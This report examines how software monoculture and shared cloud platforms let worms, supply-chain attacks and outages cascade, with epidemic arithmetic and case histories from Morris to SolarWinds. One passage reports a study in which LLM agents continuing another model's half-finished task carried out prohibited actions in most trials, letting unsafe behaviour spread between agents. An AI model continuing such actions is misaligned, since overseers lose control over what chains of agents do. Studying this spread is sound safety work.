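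|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | doubles every 28 minutes | 75% |
| 50% | 2 | doubles every 83 minutes | 25% |
| 25% | 1 | no growth | 0% |
| 20% | 0.8 | halves every 7 hours | 0% |

The last column follows from setting new infections equal to clean-ups, which gives *i* = *s* − *γ/β*. Halving the susceptible fraction from 100% to 50% cuts the long-run infected share by two-thirds. With four equal platforms, a worm that attacks only one of them can't start an outbreak. The first example left out this benefit because it assumed that every exploit reaches its whole platform.

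The attacker can respond in two ways. One is to give the worm exploits for two of the four platforms, which costs 2*c* and raises the susceptible fraction to 50%, so the worm spreads. The other is to make the worm search faster. Doubling *β* to 4 lowers the threshold to 12.5%, and four platforms are then too few to stop it. Defenders can raise the threshold by cleaning up faster. The equation assumes that cleaned machines can be reinfected, whereas patching them would shrink *s* during the outbreak.

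The Code Red I worm, which attacked Microsoft web servers at random Internet addresses, shows how *s* affects speed. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) described its spread using the equation without the clean-up term. On 19 July 2001, each infected server at first infected about 1.8 others per hour, which corresponds to *βs*, so the number of infected servers doubled about every 23 minutes. The worm shut itself off that day and resumed on 1 August, when the rate was only about 0.7 per hour and doubling took about an hour. Its code had not changed, so *β* was presumably the same and *s* must have dropped to about 40% of its earlier value. Staniford and colleagues concluded that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers between the two outbreaks. They also expected worm authors to look hardest at the most widely used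 software, because a worm spreads faster when more of its random attempts hit a vulnerable machine.

Geer estimated in his article that attackers partly controlled perhaps 15% of the world's desktop computers, but the figures he started from give 1.5%. In a steady state, the number of infected computers equals the number of new infections per day multiplied by the average number of days until repair. Geer took 30,000 new infections per day from the security company Symantec and assumed 100 days until repair and 200 million PCs in the world, which gives 3 million infected PCs. His printed sum uses 30 × 10⁴ infections per day, which is 300,000, so the published estimate is ten times too high. Geer remarked that 15% felt high, but he kept it partly because colleagues had found spyware on 70% of the desktops at one defence contractor. Spyware in one office is weak evidence of how many PCs attackers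 control worldwide.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics to AI agents that pass work to each other. The chance that at least one agent starts behaving unsafely follows Geer's formula, with decisions in place of employees. Whether the behaviour then spreads depends on *dq*, where *d* is the number of other agents that receive material from an affected agent before it recovers or someone stops it, and *q* is the chance that a recipient continues the unsafe behaviour. If *dq* is above 1, the behaviour can spread to more and more agents.

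To study *q*, the researchers gave agents the record of a half-finished task in which another model was about to do something prohibited, and told them only to continue. Across 20 scenarios and four model set-ups, the agents carried out the prohibited action in 40–95% of cases, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. If *q* were 0.4, an affected agent would have to reach more than 2.5 others for the behaviour to spread. But the experiment tested only a single handover, using records deliberately generated with a modified model. Wu and colleagues did not observe an outbreak and don't claim to have measured *d*.

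### Why there is no universal threshold

The equation assumes that an infected computer is equally likely to contact any other. That is roughly true of a worm that tries random addresses, but not of a virus that sends itself to everyone in a victim's address book. A few people have enormous address books, and many kinds of networks similarly have a few hubs with many connections, while most members have few. Researchers call such networks *scale-free*.

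The threshold disappears on an idealised network of this kind. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, simulated infections on networks of up to 8.5 million computers with an average of six links each. Even a virus that spread very slowly persisted, because it could always survive through the hubs, but it infected very few machines. If the infection rate per link is a tenth of the clean-up rate, their approximate formula puts the long-run infected share at about 7%. Halving the infection rate reduces this to about 0.25%. These results fit their data on 814 real viruses from the late 1990s, many of which survived for months at low levels. Splitting a population between platforms might not eradicate such a virus, but could make it rare.

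A phone virus that spreads only through contact lists can run out of people to reach. *Understanding the spreading patterns of mobile phone viruses* (Wang, González and colleagues, 2009) used a phone company's billing records to reconstruct who called whom, then simulated a virus that sends itself by multimedia message to every contact but infects only phones with one operating system. If that system is rare, its users form small groups cut off from one another by people with other phones. Below a market share of about 9.5%, no large outbreak is possible, even if nobody ever removes the virus from a phone. The largest operating system at the time ran on about 3% of all phones, which is why, according to the paper, no major outbreak had happened.

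In an illustrative sample of the phone network, a system with a 75% market share had 80% of its users in one connected cluster. A system with a 25% share had only 6% of its users in its largest cluster. A virus released in the largest cluster would therefore reach 60% of all phones in the first case and 1.5% in the second. Tripling the market share increased the virus's reach 40-fold.

This protection depends on how the virus travels. Wang and colleagues found no such barrier for a virus that spreads to nearby phones by Bluetooth, since people move around and eventually meet others with the same system. Market share affected only its speed. At a 1% share it took months to reach every susceptible phone, and at 30% it reached 85% of them within hours. *New generation of mobile phone viruses and corresponding countermeasures* (2010) points out that a message virus can also escape its island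 by trying phone numbers outside the victim's contact list. These extra links can connect the islands even when market share is below the threshold.

A widely used platform can also endanger people who don't use it, because they depend on machines that do. Gorman, Kulkarni and colleagues simulated this in *A Predator Prey Approach to Diversity Based Defenses in Heterogeneous Networks*, using a scale-free network of 12,000 nodes. They made 1% of the nodes vulnerable, let an attack disable them and counted how many nodes had lost all their connections, then repeated this with 2%, 3% and so on. When they chose the vulnerable nodes at random, the number of disconnected nodes rose steadily until 43% were vulnerable, and then jumped. When they started with the best-connected nodes, the jump came at about 17%. A flaw in a product used mainly at the centre of a network can therefore do great damage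 even if the product has a small market share.

The researchers warned that these percentages are not "hard numbers" on which to base decisions, and that results could vary with the network and the attack. Studies of similar networks support the warning. Cohen, Erez and colleagues calculated in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* that a network like the Internet keeps one large connected cluster until more than 99% of its nodes have failed at random. Link, LaViolette and colleagues found less resilience in *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*. In their Internet-like network, random failure of half the nodes left only about 25% of the survivors in the largest cluster, and the cluster broke up altogether when 90% failed. The three studies measure damage differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but neither of the other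 two puts the critical point near 43%.

Geer nevertheless relied on the 43% figure in 2005. He guessed that about 30% of the laptops at security conferences were Macs and 35% ran Linux, which leaves about 35% for everything else. He wrote that the participants had almost no chance of suffering a cascade. But in the worm example with *β* = 2 and *γ* = 0.5, the threshold is 25%, so a worm for any platform with a 35% share would spread.

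## How far have attacks on widely shared software spread?

As far as anyone can measure, the best-documented attacks on replicated components compromised far fewer than all the computers running them. The simplest calculations about monoculture are based on the assumption that an exploit compromises every one. Measuring the gap requires knowing how many systems ran the component, how many of those the exploit worked on, and how many it reached before something stopped it. Researchers can often estimate the last number, because infected machines can be detected when they try to infect others, but estimates of the first are often little better than guesses.

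### Most machines with the component escaped

Robert Morris released a 99-line program, now known as the Morris worm, onto the Internet on the evening of 2 November 1988. It entered computers through flaws in a mail program and a program for looking up users, by guessing passwords, and through settings that let neighbouring machines connect without a password. According to GAO (1989), the audit office of the US Congress, the Internet then connected over 60,000 computers, about three-quarters of which ran some version of the UNIX operating system. But the worm infected only two types of computer, the VAX and the Sun-3.

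Newspapers reported that the worm had infected about 6,000 computers. Someone apparently got that number by taking MIT's estimate that 10% of MIT's machines were hit and applying it to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. The worm therefore reached between 2% and 13% of UNIX computers.

The variety among UNIX machines also made them harder to repair. One major manufacturer told GAO that it sold three or four types of computer, each with several versions of UNIX, so one fix required about 12 different patches. Even so, university researchers had removed the worm from most sites by Friday evening, two days after its release. They disconnected machines and shared their own patches.

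Code Red attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server, in July 2001. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, counted more than 359,000 infected Internet addresses in less than 14 hours. A survey by the research firm Netcraft, reprinted by LWN (2001), found 8.1 million websites on Microsoft's servers that summer, 3.4 million of them active. The number of infections was about 11% of the number of active sites, but one machine can host many sites, so the share of servers infected may have been higher. Netcraft also tested secure sites on IIS, the kind that shops use, and found over 60% of them vulnerable in June (LWN 2001).

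A survey of websites would also have missed many of the victims. The number of infected machines rose sharply at about eight each morning and fell as people went home, but companies usually leave their web servers on overnight. Moore and colleagues suspect that the machines that went offline at night were office desktops whose users didn't know they were running a web server.

Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, spread in ways that are even harder to measure. It was in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to log events, and attackers could exploit it by getting certain text into the log. Developers had built Log4j into so many other products that many owners didn't know they had it. There is no reliable count of the systems that contained Log4j or of those that attackers entered, so we don't know what share the exploit reached.

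WannaCry, a worm that encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom, targeted Windows itself. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries on 12 May 2017, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. That evening a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic activated a *kill switch* by registering a web address he had noticed in the worm's code. It turned out that the worm shut down whenever that address answered.

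Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) estimates that the worm disabled a few hundred thousand computers before the kill switch was activated and broke into another two to three million afterwards without locking them. The company recorded 727,000 addresses contacting the kill switch in two weeks, many of them hundreds or thousands of times a day, which suggests that many machines shared one address. Address counts can also be too high. Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading Code Red over two weeks in August 2001, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes, because many Internet providers give the same machine a new address each time it connects.

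Eight years after signing the 2003 report on Microsoft, Bruce Schneier wrote in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that the Storm worm had affected only 1–10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most 1%. He gives no source for these figures. If there were about a billion Windows computers in 2017, even three million WannaCry intrusions would amount to 0.3%. Storm spread mainly through e-mails that tricked people into opening an attachment, so its small share partly reflects people's caution and is weaker evidence about exploits that require no user action.

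### Why identical software gave different results

Schneier attributes the gap to differences between computers that nominally run the same software. They have different patches, settings and antivirus programs, and they sit behind different firewalls. He credits the point to Marcus Ranum, a security specialist who had rejected the 2003 report from the start.

WannaCry's spread through England's National Health Service (NHS) supports this explanation well. The attack infected and locked devices at 34 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and at 603 doctors' practices and other NHS bodies. Every infected organisation had the same vulnerability. Most infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but did not have the patch. According to the National Audit Office, properly managed firewalls would have protected these organisations whether or not they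 had patched.

Of the 34 trusts, 29 were in two regions that NHS England thinks the worm hit early in the day, before the kill switch was activated. Some of the other trusts may have escaped because the worm reached them too late to lock anything.

Patching varied widely between countries. By 14 August 2001, nearly four weeks after Code Red's main outbreak, owners had patched 66% of the infected machines in Britain but only 13% of those in China. In the wp2shell attacks of July 2026, there were millions of attempts but no surge in compromised sites.

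Nearly every machine in an organisation can be vulnerable even when the worldwide share is low. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw in August 2001, sent seven of every eight probes to addresses close to the infected machine's own. Moore and colleagues explain that computers on one network are more likely to run the same software, so a nearby address may be a better target than a random one. A worm like this can infect most of one company's machines but only a very small share of machines worldwide.

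The number of infected systems also understates the number affected. Another 46 NHS trusts were not infected but reported disruption, in many cases because they had shut down their own e-mail and other systems as a precaution. Some printers and routers that Code Red could not infect still crashed or restarted because they mishandled the strange request it sent them. But infection did not always stop essential work. Of the 25 infected trusts that provided acute hospital care, 20 kept treating urgent and emergency patients throughout the weekend, and five had to send some patients elsewhere.

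### A small population infected in ten minutes

On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm attacked Microsoft's SQL Server 2000, a database program, and MSDE, a smaller edition of it. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) identified about 75,000 infected machines and think the real number was higher. The worm reached over 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Nobody seems to have published how many copies of the software were running, so the share of all copies that the worm infected is unknown.

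Slammer spread so fast because the whole worm fit in a single 404-byte message that needed no reply. An infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 per second on average in the early phase. Code Red was slower because it had to wait for each address to answer before it could send itself.

These figures are enough to check the epidemic equation. The Internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so with 75,000 vulnerable machines, about one in 57,000 random messages would reach one. At 4,000 messages per second, each infected machine would find a new victim every 14 seconds, and the number of infections would double about every 10 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds. The small difference could be because there were more than 75,000 vulnerable machines,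 or because the average sending rate is a rough figure.

The Slammer worm spread faster than any worm before it, even though less than 0.002% of all Internet addresses led to a vulnerable machine. Its very high contact rate (*β*) made up for the tiny susceptible fraction (*s*). Moore and colleagues concluded that software running on only 20,000 Internet machines was now a worthwhile target for attackers, since a worm like Slammer could infect all of them in under an hour. Rarity therefore gives software little protection against this kind of worm.

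Diversity would still have limited the damage. If the 75,000 machines had been split equally among four database programs, and Slammer had worked on only one of them, the worm would have infected only a quarter of the machines. Its doubling time would have risen to about 34 seconds, still far too fast for administrators to respond.

Administrators reacted quickly by human standards, and many sites were blocking Slammer's messages within an hour. This was easy because the worm used a channel that few important services needed. But the earliest blocks came long after the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine, so they only reduced the traffic. That traffic caused most of the harm by slowing or cutting off whole networks. The affected systems included data-entry terminals for emergency calls in Bellevue, Washington, and part of Bank of America's cash machine network.

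### Packages that infect other packages

A different kind of worm has become common since September 2025. JavaScript developers download libraries, called packages, from a public registry named npm. The Shai-Hulud worm spreads through the accounts of package maintainers. According to IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026), attackers first take over a maintainer's account, usually with a deceptive message or through a weakness in how the maintainer releases software. They then publish a malicious version of the maintainer's package.

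When a developer installs the poisoned version, a script runs automatically and searches the computer for passwords and access keys. If it finds keys that allow publishing, it adds the worm to every package those keys control. Each of those packages can then infect the computer of anyone who installs it. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) notes that the attacker doesn't have to do anything more after taking over the first account.

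An npm worm doesn't need a programming error in the package, because developers trust the maintainer's updates. Many of the computers infected by Code Red and WannaCry lacked an available patch. An npm worm instead infects the computers of people who install new versions promptly, while anyone who stays on an older version is safe. Differences between versions therefore still protect many users.

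The second wave, in November 2025, compromised 796 packages with more than 20 million downloads a week, according to figures from the monitoring company Datadog cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). That is well under 0.1% of the millions of packages in the npm registry. A variant called ChainDrop went further in August 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports over 400 affected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, reports about three times as many.

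Two billion installs a month is about 23 times the download rate of the packages in the November wave. The difference seems to come mainly from which packages the attackers reached. ChainDrop's packages included Keyv and Cacheable, popular libraries that store data for other programs. As in the scale-free networks, a few heavily connected packages can matter more than hundreds of obscure ones.

None of these figures is a count of infected computers. Download counts include every version of a package, and automated systems that build software may download the same package many times a day. Only people who installed a poisoned version before its removal ran the worm. The number of victims could be a very small fraction of two billion, and the available figures aren't enough to estimate it.

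Later outbreaks were much smaller. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a known Shai-Hulud payload reappeared in September 2026 after 111 days, in just four package releases. On 8 October a variant appeared in one release of the Tensorlake package, and the registry no longer offers that release. Poisoned packages are also a problem outside npm. In March 2026 attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a Python library that many programs use to connect to AI models.

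Removing the poisoned package doesn't always end an infection. IntelFusions describes cases from the incident-response company Sygnia in which victims had used their own poisoned packages internally, so rebuilding a machine and reinstalling their software could restart the infection.

### What the attackers didn't try

These attacks may be a poor guide to what a capable attacker could do. Most of the people behind them made serious mistakes, wanted money or didn't try to do much damage, so the number of machines the attacks reached is not an upper limit. How the four worm outbreaks ended gives this objection some support.

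| Worm | Systems that ran the component | Systems reached | Time | What ended the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | about 45,000 UNIX computers | 1,000–6,000 | overnight | disconnection and patches |
| Code Red, July 2001 | unknown; 3.4 million active IIS sites | 359,000 | under 14 hours | the worm's own timer |
| Slammer, 2003 | unknown | at least 75,000 | 10 minutes for most | few vulnerable machines left |
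| WannaCry, 2017 | perhaps a billion Windows computers | over 200,000, perhaps 3 million | one day for the first 200,000 | kill switch |

The Morris worm and Code Red could have done more harm than they did. Morris meant his worm to infect each computer only once, according to GAO's *Information Security* (2001), but a bug made it copy itself hundreds of times and crash the machines, so victims noticed it at once. Experts told GAO that a slightly improved version could have erased files, or secretly altered them for weeks before anyone noticed. Code Red's timer made infected servers stop spreading the worm and flood the White House website with traffic. The attack went to one fixed numerical address, so the White House avoided it by moving its site to another.

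Slammer did nothing except copy itself. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who studied it, told SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. Moore and colleagues were more worried about a version that stopped sending messages after ten minutes. It could have stayed on more than 75,000 machines for later use, and identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days. Code Red II left a back door on infected servers that let anyone run commands on them.

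The evidence about reach is more mixed. WannaCry supports the objection best, because its creators had built in the kill switch that stopped it. Kryptos Logic believes the worm could otherwise have infected tens of millions of computers. The company was proud of helping to stop it and had a reason to stress the danger, but if two or three million machines were still open to attack afterwards, WannaCry hadn't run out of computers to infect.

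Code Red's spread also depended on a small programming choice. In the first version, every copy tried the same list of addresses, so infected machines kept probing the same targets and the worm spread slowly for a week. Someone then released a version that gave each copy a different random list, and it infected 359,000 machines within a day. Growth was already slowing when the timer stopped the worm at midnight, so a few more hours would have added victims but probably not multiplied the total.

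Slammer supports the other reading. Its spread was limited by the number of machines that ran the unpatched software and accepted its messages from the Internet. Its author made two errors in the arithmetic for choosing addresses, yet the worm still found over 90% of these vulnerable machines. A more skilled author could have done far more damage to them, but could not have reached many others with the same exploit.

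Microsoft had also issued patches for the flaws used by Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry between three weeks and six months before the attacks. More computers would have been vulnerable to a zero-day attack. But a firewall that blocked the worm's messages would still have stopped it, and a worm written for Windows 7 might still have failed on other versions. A better attacker could therefore remove the part of the gap that came from patches and the worm authors' mistakes, but would need more exploits or more preparation to overcome differences in settings and exposure. The surviving measurements don't show how large each part was.

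The npm worms' creators are the least careless of these attackers. They mainly steal access keys, but some versions of the worms can also destroy data. If the November 2025 worm could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen, it shredded the files in the user's home folder. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats this as the best real-world evidence that an attack can combine fast spread with a destructive payload, but notes that the published analysis does not show that every infection used the payload.

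Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, reports that the Tensorlake variant installed a program to watch the access keys it had stolen from GitHub. If the owner cancelled those keys, the program deleted the entire home folder. Security teams normally cancel stolen keys before cleaning the machine, so anyone who followed the usual procedure would lose their files.

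## What happens when a cloud platform or update channel that everyone uses fails?

A fault in a cloud platform or an automatic update can reach thousands of organisations whose own systems have little in common, because they have already allowed the provider to run code on their machines, check their passwords or carry their traffic. Worms such as WannaCry, by contrast, had to break into each computer separately, and differences in patches, settings and firewalls kept them out of most.

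### What customers of a cloud platform share

A cloud company rents out computing power, storage and ready-made programs that run in its data centres. It groups the data centres into *regions*, such as London or Northern Virginia, and divides most regions into zones with separate power supplies. A customer can keep a spare copy of a system in another zone or region. The spare copy protects well against fires and power cuts, but less well against a fault in something that all the zones or regions use.

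Customers of a cloud platform share its management layer, which engineers call the *control plane*. When a customer orders a new server or changes a security rule, the control plane translates the request into instructions for the *data plane*, the machines that do the work. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes this division in a Microsoft service that receives web traffic for hundreds of thousands of customers and passes it on to their sites. Even customers that run completely different software rely on the same control plane to configure how traffic reaches their sites.

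Customers also share a login service, which checks who a user is and then issues a *token*, a digital pass that the user's computer presents to email, file storage and other services. Exchange, Teams, SharePoint and several other Microsoft products depend on one login service. M3TC's *SERVICE ADVISORY* (2026) reported that many of them had problems at once on 31 August 2026. Messageware, a company that sells add-ons for Microsoft's email software, writes that Microsoft traced what seems to be the same outage to its "core authentication configuration".

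An application that receives a token usually checks the login service's signature on it instead of the user's password. The service makes that signature with its *signing key*, a secret number that nobody else should have. Anyone who steals the key can make valid tokens for any user of an application that trusts it. A long password or a code sent to the user's phone doesn't prevent this, because the thief doesn't have to log in.

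Finally, an *update channel* delivers new code or data from a supplier to its customers' machines, which install any update the supplier has signed. Customers may have very different firewalls, but all of them let the channel through.

### Accidents that reached everyone

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released a routine update to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update was a data file that required Falcon to compare 21 values, but Falcon had only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing value from memory it should not have read, and Windows crashed. SecurityWeek reports that CrowdStrike had no test for this case.

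Cautious customers had set Falcon to stay one or two versions behind the latest, but that setting applied only to the program. The data files went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but a computer that crashes whenever it starts may never run long enough to download a correction, so staff had to repair many machines by hand. The number of working copies of Falcon on Windows took ten days to return to about 99% of its earlier level, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

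TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that Microsoft estimated the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows devices. But CrowdStrike sells mainly to organisations, and its customers included hospitals and airlines. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. A hospital with a second operating system could therefore have kept some of its machines working, even if all of them ran Falcon.

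The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 and 20 October 2025 began with an empty address record for DynamoDB, a database service. Programs find online services through the *domain name system* (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that in Northern Virginia one automatic program draws up lists of addresses for DynamoDB, and three copies of another program put the lists into effect. One of the three copies had fallen far behind. It had checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the list, a newer one had taken effect, and it overwrote that one. A second copy then deleted the old list as obsolete, which left DynamoDB's name with no addresses.

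AWS ran three copies in separate zones so that one could take over if another failed. This redundancy caused the failure, because two of the copies were changing the same record at the same time.

Engineers restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. Many other AWS services store data in DynamoDB. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with them, and when DynamoDB came back, it had so many servers to contact that its attempts timed out before they could finish. Servers already running stayed up, but customers could not start new ones. DW's *Outage at Amazon cloud service unit causes major disruption* (2025) lists Duolingo and Snapchat among the affected services.

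Using other regions protected customers only partially. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, but some could not log in to AWS's management website, even for other regions. AWS's technical support centre switched to another region as planned, but then blocked legitimate customers because a system that looks up their accounts was returning invalid responses.

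Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that receives web traffic, failed worldwide nine days later. A sequence of changes had produced a configuration that crashed the machines handling this traffic. Microsoft sends out configurations in stages and checks the health of the machines after each stage. This configuration passed every check because the crash came later, during a clean-up step. By then the configuration had spread to every location and replaced the "last known good" copy that Microsoft kept for emergencies. The crashed machines had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations from scratch, which took about four and a half hours.

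According to Tiwari and colleagues, Microsoft's safeguards had blocked another incompatible configuration earlier that month, but engineers bypassed them while cleaning up by hand, and on 9 October the fault disrupted about 6% of the service in Europe and 16% in Africa.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, also had an outage on 18 November. Every few minutes it sends all its machines a file that helps them tell human visitors from automated ones. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries, taking it past the 200 entries the software could accept. ChatGPT, Spotify and X were among the sites that went down, according to Axios' *Cloudflare crashed. So did your favorite internet sites* (2025). Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Many customers could not change their settings in the meantime,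 because Cloudflare's own login page used one of the products that had failed.

Cloudflare was replacing its traffic software at the time, so some customers were on a new version and others on an old one. The same file disrupted both versions. The new one returned error pages. The old one kept running but rated every visitor as a likely bot, so sites that blocked bots also blocked people, while sites that ignored the rating were unaffected. Some customers therefore avoided disruption because Cloudflare was running two versions.

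The largest such failure of 2026 hit Microsoft's email and office service, Microsoft 365, on 12 November. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) reports that it affected millions of users, and *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it affected 74 countries. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) says it lasted over 24 hours and lists police departments, schools, governments, OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected.

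According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the cause was a Windows defect found only in a configuration Microsoft used for its email service. The defect had lain dormant since an update in July. On 12 November, maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, Teams traffic had moved to the email servers, and North American usage was at its peak. Microsoft says its servers could normally have handled all three at once, but the defect made them freeze under the extra load. The service automatically moved traffic away from the frozen servers, which presumably added to the load on the rest.

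These events were all accidents. They are good evidence of how many organisations depend on the same component, but they don't show that an attacker could have taken control of it. Almost any bad file can crash a program. To control the program, an attacker needs a way to make it run chosen commands, or a key or password that it accepts. The accidents do show which machines an attacker could reach after taking over one of these channels, since a malicious file would have gone to the same machines as the faulty one.

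### Attackers who reached the centre

The attackers behind NotPetya broke into the update servers of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used for their taxes, and used them to deliver destructive software on 27 June 2017. The US and British governments identified the attackers as Russian military hackers. Once inside a company, NotPetya spread through the same Windows flaw as WannaCry and with passwords it found in the memory of infected computers. Those passwords could let it infect even a fully patched computer if that computer's administrator had recently logged in to an infected one.

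NotPetya scrambled the disks of infected computers and demanded a ransom, but paying did not restore the files. It spread abroad because many foreign companies had offices or partners in Ukraine, and Microsoft saw infections in 64 other countries. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, according to its chairman. The White House later put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. M.E.Doc had little importance outside Ukraine, so a supplier's market share does not reliably indicate how much damage its update channel can do.

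In 2023 a Chinese hacking group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as those on Outlook.com. Because of a separate mistake, its email service for organisations also accepted tokens signed with that key. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up by the US government, found that the group had read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group took about 60,000 messages from the State Department. These organisations could not have kept the intruders out by patching their own computers, because the faulty check was in Microsoft's service.

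In July 2025, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's login service and directory for organisations, that could have given an attacker access to far more than email (CVE-2025-55241). Microsoft's services use special tokens to act on behalf of users when they exchange data with each other. Mollema obtained such a token in his own test directory and changed the request to name a user in a different directory. An old Microsoft interface accepted the request because it did not check which directory the token came from.

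An attacker could have impersonated an organisation's most powerful administrator this way, then created accounts, changed permissions and reached its email and cloud servers. Mollema wrote that the flaw would probably have let him take over every Entra ID directory in the world, except those in separate national clouds. The target's security settings would not have stopped him, and reading its directory would have left no record visible to the target. He tested the method only on directories he was allowed to use. Microsoft said it had found no sign that anyone had abused the flaw.

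This is the closest known case to one exploit that works everywhere. Still, administrator rights in a directory don't automatically give control of everything an organisation owns. An attacker couldn't have reached machines that don't use Microsoft's login service, at least at first.

### More access than the intruders could use

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion and inserted a back door. SolarWinds signed the compromised updates and distributed them between March and June 2020. It told American regulators that up to 18,000 customers had installed one.

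The intruders went much further with only roughly 0.6% of the 18,000. In February 2021, the White House official Anne Neuberger counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies in this group.

The back door stayed inactive for up to two weeks and then sent information to the intruders, who chose which victims to pursue. They then did much of the work by hand, learning how each network was arranged, finding the accounts worth stealing and looking for useful documents. Microsoft's analysts found that the intruders also prepared separate tools for their targets, with different file names and server addresses, so that a discovery by one victim would not help the others.

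Suppose going through each network took two people two weeks. The 109 known victims would have required about eight person-years of work, and all 18,000 networks about 1,400. Brad Smith, then Microsoft's president, told the US Senate that at least 1,000 engineers had probably worked on the attack. Microsoft was a victim and had a reason to make the attackers sound formidable. But even 1,000 people would have needed more than a year to go through every network, and the back door became public knowledge after nine months.

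Labour was only one of the limits. Many of the 18,000 organisations would have been of no interest to a spy, and every extra break-in raised the risk of discovery. The numbers don't show how much each of these reasons mattered, but they do show that gaining access to a network and using it are separate steps, and that the second can take a careful human team far more work. AI agents that could do this follow-up work would remove much of the labour limit, though not the risk of discovery.

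The limit also depends on what the attacker wants. NotPetya's creators didn't have to study each victim, because their program destroyed whatever it reached. If the SolarWinds intruders had wanted to wipe disks, they could have sent one command to every back door that was still in contact. The small number of victims in 2020 is therefore reassuring about espionage, but it is very weak evidence that an act of sabotage would have few victims too.

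### One operator, one repair

The best argument for centralisation is the speed of repair. Microsoft fixed the Entra ID flaw for every customer three days after Mollema reported it, without any of them having to act. If each organisation had run its own copy of the directory, many would still have been vulnerable weeks later, as happened with GitHub's Enterprise Server. Microsoft also blocked and replaced the stolen signing key within about two weeks of the State Department's warning, which made the key useless everywhere, including at organisations that never learned of the theft.

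A large operator can also apply what it learns from one failure to every customer. After the October outage, AWS switched off the faulty address program worldwide until it could fix it.

*Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026), by the data-centre research company Uptime Institute, finds that cloud services were available more of the time in 2025 than before, but that the worst cases got worse. A single company may reasonably prefer the better average, but a country has more reason to worry about the worst case, because its hospitals, shops and banks can't cover for each other if they all stop on the same day.

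Quick repair also depends on someone noticing the problem. Microsoft should have retired the 2016 signing key by 2021, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, and the company never established how the intruders got it. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft, partly because it paid extra for detailed records of who had opened its mail, which customers with the basic service did not have. The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate.

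An update channel that can deliver a fix within minutes can spread a mistake just as quickly. Cloudflare sends out its bot-detection file every few minutes because the operators of malicious bots change their methods quickly. Azure Front Door used to send customers' changes around the world in five to ten minutes. After the October outages, Microsoft slowed this to about 45 minutes, which gives it more time to catch faults but also delays urgent security rules.

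Microsoft planned to shorten the delay again with a program it calls the Food Taster. A separate process on each server loads every new configuration first, and the processes that handle customers' traffic accept it only if the first one doesn't crash. This protects well against files that crash a program, which makes accidents less likely, but it would not by itself stop a malicious file that loads normally, as in an attack like SolarWinds.

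Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025, which took down 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan to make failures smaller. According to Cloudflare, it later built Snapstone, which releases configuration changes gradually, monitors for problems and reverses the changes automatically if it finds any. These measures limit how far a fault can spread within a single platform. If a fault appears when only 1% of machines have a new file, the release stops before the file reaches the rest.

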